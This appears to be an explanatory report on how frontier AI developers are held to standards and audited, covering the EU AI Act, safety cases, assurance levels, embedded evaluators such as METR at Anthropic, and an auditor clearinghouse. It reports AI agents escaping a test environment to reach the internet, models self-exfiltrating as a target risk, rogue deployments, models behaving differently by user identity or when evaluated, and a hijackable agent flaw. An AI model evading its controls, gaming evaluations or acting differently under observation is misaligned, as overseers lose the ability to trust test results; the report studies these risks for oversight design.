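There seems to be no agreed performance standard for catastrophic risk. One of the closest is AILuminate, a benchmark released in December 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. It sends a chatbot thousands of hazardous requests and grades the share of unacceptable answers, with the top grade for less than 0.1%. Weapons of mass destruction are one of its 12 categories. But it was designed for conversation, so a good grade would have revealed little about agents that break out of a test. Developers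 also publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, but each company writes its own and can revise them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord have set January 2027 dates for standards on internal controls.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These systems must, for example, be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the matching part of the law.

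In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Legislators did not settle the Act's final text until 2024, and the committee writing the standards relied on volunteers from more than 30 countries who had to reach consensus. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard treats risk mainly as a threat to an organisation's objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of the harms the Act covers, such as discrimination, are also much harder to measure than steam pressure.

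In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public comment. That month the two bodies also decided to drop a voting stage for the most delayed standards, hoping to have them ready by the end of 2026.

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies complained that they could not prepare without the delayed standards. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Slow standards committees therefore delayed the main rules by 16 months. Any government that makes its law depend on standards that do not yet exist runs the same risk.

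### Rules for the most capable models

Those standards are for high-risk uses. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. To help developers meet them, independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Their developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer has to decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, test the model, compare the results with those limits, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding, and since August 2026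 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The code is closer to a performance standard than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but each developer proposes its own limits and has to defend them to the regulator.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and works on test methods. In January 2026, NIST issued draft guidance on running automated benchmarks, and in February CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents. This work could make test results easier to compare, but it doesn't set a minimum result that a model must achieve to pass.

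The centre's director resigned in July after about three months, as Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?*, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. Also in July, American officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models, according to Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

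### Safety cases

Even without a pass mark, a developer can set out why it thinks a system is safe and let others look for mistakes. This structured argument, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator must argue that its operation is safe, so inspectors do not have to find every fault on their own.

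Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to AI in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including its models, software and staff, and where it will run.
2. Replace the vague aim of avoiding catastrophe with specific outcomes to prevent, such as a model copying itself off the company's servers.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, for example that the servers are secure.
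4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to do so together.

A safety case for OpenAI's July test would have had trouble with steps 3 and 6, because the company wrongly assumed that its agents were isolated from the internet and from one another.

Developers can use four types of argument in steps 5 and 6. They can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe anywhere, or that controls such as monitoring would stop it. For a more capable system, they might argue that it is trustworthy and would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. Eventually they may have to rely on other AI systems, already shown to be credible, to judge whether a new one is safe. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen examples of these arguments on practicality, strength and whether they would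 still work for very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and left many hazards unresolved. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval when new evidence undermines the safety case. Under that rule, OpenAI's test would have lost its approval in late May, when staff saw agents reach the internet.

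### Why test results are hard to trust

Safety cases still need evidence, and rare failures are hard to measure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester therefore needs about three million runs without a failure. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use.

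A finding from August 2026 suggests that they may not. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) tested whether models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The researchers, some of them at Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

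The models predicted what they would do in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline requests. When the user was a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower. The differences were larger for a few individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as predicted and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

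Other companies' models showed a similar pattern. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident about their own conduct when the user was Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. A model's written reasoning often would not reveal the cause. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the written reasoning from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in less than 3% of that from the latest GPT and Claude models.

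The average effects are small, and Claude refused well-known AI figures about as often as it refused anyone else. Much of the experiment also measured models' predictions of their own behaviour, which may differ from what they do. Zhong and colleagues do not consider the behaviour obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. Anthropic also cautions that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. Unlike a boiler, a model may behave differently depending on who appears to be using it, so a standard test would have to specify the apparent user as well as the question, and testers would have to vary both.

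Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST, think the science is too immature to certify a model on one set of results. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead, and describing early results as provisional. This suits models that change every few weeks, but it has the same weakness as management standards unless an outsider regularly tests the models themselves.

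### How sure can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal from AVERI and others, would at least make clear how much confidence each audit deserves. McGregor is one of its co-authors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking that could expose a dishonest company:

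1. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems with some non-public information but rely heavily on what the company provides. This is the best current practice. The findings can support limited conclusions about those systems, provided that the company has been truthful.
2. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Their conclusions can therefore cover how the company makes decisions as well as how a model behaves.
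3. At AAL-3, auditors take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. They can be more confident that nothing important lies outside the audit, though they cannot rule out deception as firmly as at the top level.
4. At AAL-4, access and checking are thorough enough for auditors to rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result.

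Depending on the level, auditors could have access to a model's internal workings, its training process, records of the company's computing use, governance documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, partly because the technology for checking some claims securely does not exist. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably rank near the bottom of the scale, because OpenAI restricted it so tightly.

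The levels measure confidence in the audit, so a company could undergo an AAL-4 audit and turn out to be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. That would deal with changing models better than an annual certificate does, but auditors would still need standards to judge the company against.

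### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to write those standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it, and the SEC supervises it.

The AI body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive or bypass safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some secret, so that developers could not train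 models on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown. Industry would provide most of the money, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for a US-led AI watchdog, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a body like the one Hassabis proposed. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have one working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

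The White House plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. By late September the three companies were planning to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that no one had explained how it would enforce its rules.

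### Would the leading companies write their own rules?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs limits but objects to who would write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Tests that are cheap for Google could be expensive for a small rival, and developers of open models fear that the new standards body will shut them out. Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in this dispute.

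The authority could also be too lenient with its founders. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the two-firm game, a firm facing such a small penalty would still do better by being careless. Kahn also cites a consultancy that identified at least 13 brokerages it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label, which FINRA had given to no firm in the first year. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the SEC, the planned AI authority would answer to no public body.

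Industry experts can nevertheless write good standards, such as the ASME boiler code, but even that code was open to abuse. In 1971 an executive whose company made a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of the ASME committee responsible for that part of the code. He and the chairman arranged for ASME to issue a letter implying that a device made by a competitor, Hydrolevel, was unsafe, and his sales staff showed it to customers. Hydrolevel sued, but it had sold its assets for salvage by the time the Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law in 1982.

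Nguyen and colleagues propose to separate the jobs that Hassabis would combine. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of deciding what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. The companies would also have to promise access and funding together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This answers much of Gomez's objection, but it needs a neutral source of money, which Nguyen and colleagues do not name.

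## Who should check the companies that build the most capable AI?

Standards have little effect unless someone checks that developers meet them. Governments could do this themselves through testing institutes. Developers could hire auditors or let embedded evaluators work in their offices. A public body could also accredit independent verification organisations (IVOs) to do the checking. The table compares how these designs usually work. IVOs are still mostly a proposal, so for them it describes how supporters expect them to work.

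| Design | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Access | What the checker may publish | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Government | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to give | What the institute and developer agree | Private warning; no power to block release |
| Auditor hired by the company | Company | Company | What the contract allows | Usually what the company allows | Company decides |
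| Embedded evaluator | Company | Company or donors | Close to an employee's | Conclusions, with redactions | Publicity; company may end the access |
| Accredited IVO | Company, from an approved list | Company | What the accrediting body requires | What the accrediting body requires | Loss of certificate |

Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, and CAISI in the United States test frontier models that developers submit voluntarily. Their staff can get security clearances, which helps them test whether a model could assist with a weapon. They have also found faults that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have used the flaws to control the agent's computer session and impersonate the person on other sites. OpenAI says it fixed them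 within one business day. But neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the test.

Hiring an auditor is the quickest option to set up because it needs no new law. The company chooses the auditor, agrees on what the auditor will examine and pays for the work. That gives the auditor much the same reason to please its client as Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

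Supporters of IVOs want private expertise under public control. A typical version works like this:

1. A public body decides which outcomes matter and accredits organisations that it considers competent and independent.
2. A developer chooses one of them and pays it to examine the developer's models and practices.
3. If the developer passes, it gets a certificate, which may give it some protection in lawsuits.
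4. The public body withdraws accreditation from any IVO that certifies carelessly.

Credit rating is a discouraging precedent. American regulators officially recognized a few rating agencies, but the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so a bank could take its business to whichever agency was most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. An AI developer could likewise choose the most lenient IVO unless somebody else made the choice.

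### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the power to check their claims.

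Oversight so far relies more on trust than on verification. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Developers now only have to disclose how much they use outside evaluators. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Ziosi accepts that California needs a stronger system of evaluation, and treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

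New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final law does not. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that does require audits. A Massachusetts bill had not become law by early December.

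In Congress, the FRONTIER Act had not become law either, and Anthropic had been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

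The draft would also override some state laws, possibly including Illinois's new audit requirement, so Mowshowitz doubts that it would be better than no federal law. Anthropic said the wording about state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In a public reply to critics, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. He also listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including its support for SB 53, which he said the company had wanted to be stronger.

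At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined the federal law he would like. It would cover risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI development, partly to prevent AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors.

### The White House accord

For now, the main national arrangement is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and then bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board should receive all the reports and make sure the company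 fixes the problems.

The accord has no public board to inspect the auditors' work, whereas American accounting has had one since 2002. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls the accord's weakness a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may audit.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor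 by signing a contract, and the public might wait a long time for the audit's results.

The people involved disagree about whether more should follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

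### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. He argued that promises to slow down mean little unless outsiders can see whether a company is keeping them.

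Outsiders usually had much less access. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 just before this, for example, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. It received no payment. METR wrote a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text.

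Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model is not enough, for three reasons. First, some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, before release. Second, much depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. But the July break-in, which involved an internal model and unmonitored tests, supports at least the first two reasons.

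In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run outside the company's control.

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's commitment on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they may publish their conclusions without a company veto, although Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and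 with the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI has done less than it first promised, which it could do without breaking any rule because the commitment was voluntary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

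### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is low, and it has asked METR to review parts of those reports. The reviews show what outsiders can learn with different amounts of access.

In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the February report's section on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too vague to be much evidence about risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

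In its next report, in August, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July. METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They took much less reassurance from its safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

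If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do harm, that reassurance does not extend to a more capable model. Anthropic could therefore be right about July's models and still have no good way to show that the next ones are safe.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and their engagement began before the new arrangement for embedded evaluators. Because the reviewers had only the internal report, they could look for gaps in Anthropic's argument but could not search its records for incidents missing from the report, or test whether the monitoring caught what Anthropic thought it did. This put the review close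 to the bottom of the AI Assurance Levels scale.

On 5 November METR published two more documents, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The other document measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), it found that the company was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

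As METR's access improved, Anthropic kept more of the evidence secret. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. In November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers can therefore see METR's main conclusions but often have to trust its account of the evidence behind them.

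### Are the evaluators independent?

If readers have to trust METR's judgement, its ties to Anthropic matter a great deal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre where some of those companies' employees also have desks. The rules for accountants are much stricter, and an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to leave the audit to a colleague.

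Many people at METR and Anthropic also share a set of beliefs. Both organisations grew partly out of a small community that formed around the fear of an AI catastrophe. Because of this shared background, critics like Gyges expect evaluators to be lenient with their friends, while people who think the fear is exaggerated expect them to be too strict and to look only for the dangers their community worries about.

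People also move between AI policy work and AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, for example, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the developer pays them nothing now.

METR's record is a partial answer. It has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company's monitoring looked weak and that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have kept quiet about some of this. But in all three reviews METR concluded, as Anthropic had, that the risk was low. A fair reviewer would say so if the risk really was low, but a reviewer reluctant to accuse friends of endangering the public might say the same. More reviews by the same people cannot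 settle the matter, though a review of the same evidence by people without those ties would help.

Anthropic's rules require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of several evaluators should also reduce the influence of any one group's beliefs. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture is a more doubtful choice because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on one partner, but the staff who sell Claude would not want their colleagues who evaluate it to write a damning report.

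#### Lessons from bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government examiners work inside the largest American banks. The examiners' record supports some of Gyges's worries. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Even an examiner paid by the government finds it harder to accuse people of recklessness when they share an office every day.

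Having more examiners did not guarantee success either. In 2012 one federal regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, roughly ten times as many people as METR had at Anthropic. They failed to stop a series of trades that lost the bank about $6 billion, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had kept important information from them.

Bank regulators try to limit regulatory capture by moving lead examiners to a different bank every few years. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, and each would worry about an evaluator who had just learned its secrets moving to a rival. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR can only publish what it finds and complain publicly if Anthropic asks it to leave. That threat has some force because Anthropic has made its willingness to admit evaluators part of its reputation, but it would have much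 less force at a company that cared little about being known for this.

#### Who can check the redacted evidence?

Some redaction is reasonable. Some details of how a company trains its models could help competitors or criminals, and without a right to withhold them, a company would probably show evaluators much less. But redaction also prevents other researchers from examining the reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this drawback is especially serious now. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants already agree on how to check a set of accounts. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying"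 and "auditing" premature. If the important evidence stays private, other researchers can't use it to find mistakes in an evaluator's judgement or to develop better methods.

METR gave some support to her argument in November, when it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One remedy would be to let a second group, independent of both the company and the first evaluators, read the full evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

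### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

In every arrangement that developers have made so far, the company decides who will examine it. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to take away that choice. Congress would create a clearinghouse with four main tasks:

1. It would oversee the firms that audit AI.
2. It would accredit them against minimum standards.
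3. It would collect a fee from AI companies that opt in, and use the money to pay for audits and to help new audit firms start.
4. It would decide which auditor examines which company.

Private auditors would still do the work, and the industry would still pay them, but they would no longer need to please the companies they examine.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays its auditor $2 million a year and will probably keep it for another five years, so the contract is worth $10 million. If a harsh report makes the company 30 percentage points more likely to choose someone else, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If inspectors catch one false report in ten, an auditor that cared only about money would be honest only if the penalty for a false report was more than $30 million. Under the clearinghouse, the next assignment does not depend on whether the company liked the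 last report, so honesty costs the auditor nothing and even a small penalty makes it the better choice. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment, central payment and rechecking together made auditors much more honest.

Assigned auditors could still have conflicts of interest. An audit firm might hope to sell the company other services, and an individual auditor might hope to work there, so the clearinghouse would also need rules about both. Few firms may be able to examine a frontier developer, and if there are only four or five, each company will meet the same auditors repeatedly. The proposal would finance new firms to address this, but they would need time to gain experience.

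The opt-in fee is a greater weakness. A developer that expects to do well in an audit has a reason to join, but one that expects to do badly can stay out and save its money. With so few frontier developers, one departure could also cut the budget sharply. Congress could make membership compulsory, or insurers and large customers could refuse to deal with non-members.

Neither the clearinghouse nor a company's own choice of auditor solves the scientific problem that Cotra describes, because even an honest auditor will get unreliable results from a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it warns that researchers still find it very hard to design tests that measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree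 about which risks matter most.

The clearinghouse and embedded evaluators are usually proposed separately, but a government could combine them. A neutral body could choose and pay the evaluators who work in a developer's offices, and decide when to replace them. These evaluators would have the access that METR has at Anthropic without depending on the company for it.

### The case for a public agency

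Unlike an invited evaluator, an agency with legal powers could demand access to every developer, including those that refuse to cooperate, and could read evidence that a company would not show to its rivals or the public. It could also act on what it found. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold, no outsider had the power to make the company respond. An agency also answers, at least indirectly, to the people who would suffer from an accident.

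The Federation of American Scientists doubts that American agencies can still check AI companies independently, and cites two Supreme Court cases. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which gives less weight to an agency's expertise. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, and the Federation expects more partisan influence as a result. CAISI has had difficulty keeping a director, which suggests that politics can already disrupt this kind of work.

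But the Federation's clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president could pressure it too. An administration that disliked strict auditors might refuse to accredit them. Private auditors offer some protection, because officials would have to influence several organisations rather than one, and the auditors could protest publicly. But they would still need the government's permission to work.

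Public agencies also struggle to attract people who could earn far more at a frontier developer. This is a good reason for an agency to buy in technical help, but not to leave the final decision to the company. American states divided the work this way for boilers. Insurers' employees inspected them, and the state could disqualify the inspectors.

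## Which social conventions would reduce the risk, and how do conventions take hold?

Inspectors can examine only what they know about. No outsider was there to object on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test of its agents continue. The staff acted partly on what they thought their colleagues and managers would expect of them. Such expectations can change without a new law.

### Why people keep to a convention

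In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a telephone call that is cut off. If both people ring back, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, nobody calls. In Lewis's town the original caller rang back, which worked because everyone expected it.

Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Everyone also knows this about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everybody does them.

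The caller in Lewis's example loses nothing by ringing back. Most safety practices require some sacrifice, and a company may gain by skipping them while others keep to them. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, calls the patterns of behavior in such cases social norms. People follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and also believe that others think they should. In everyday English, "convention" covers both social norms and cases like Lewis's.

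The two-firm game, in which a careless firm always scored one point more, can show how a norm changes behaviour. Suppose a careless firm loses *s* points through disapproval when its rival is careful, for example because good researchers refuse to join it. It loses nothing when both firms are careless, because neither stands out. A careless firm then gets 4 − *s* against a careful rival and still gets 2 against a careless one.

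If a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, its average score is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) for being careful and (4 − *s*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*) for being careless. Being careful is better when *sq* > 1. If *s* = 2, this condition holds whenever the firm thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Two firms that trust each other will therefore stay careful, while an otherwise identical pair without that trust will stay careless.

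### How large a minority does it take?

A group stuck with a bad convention may need only some of its members to change. Estimates of how many have ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people, randomly divided into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money otherwise. Nobody knew how large the group was, yet every group soon settled on one name.

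The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other participants switched. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

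The participants had no attachment to the old name and lost nothing by changing once enough others had. Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to vary and warn against treating 25% as universal. The experiment is a fair guide to conventions such as how to label text written by AI, where people mainly want to do what others do, but a poor one to whether companies will slow down. If two of the six companies that signed the White House accord slowed down, they would be a third of the group, but the other four could profit from the delay.

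### The pause on recombinant DNA

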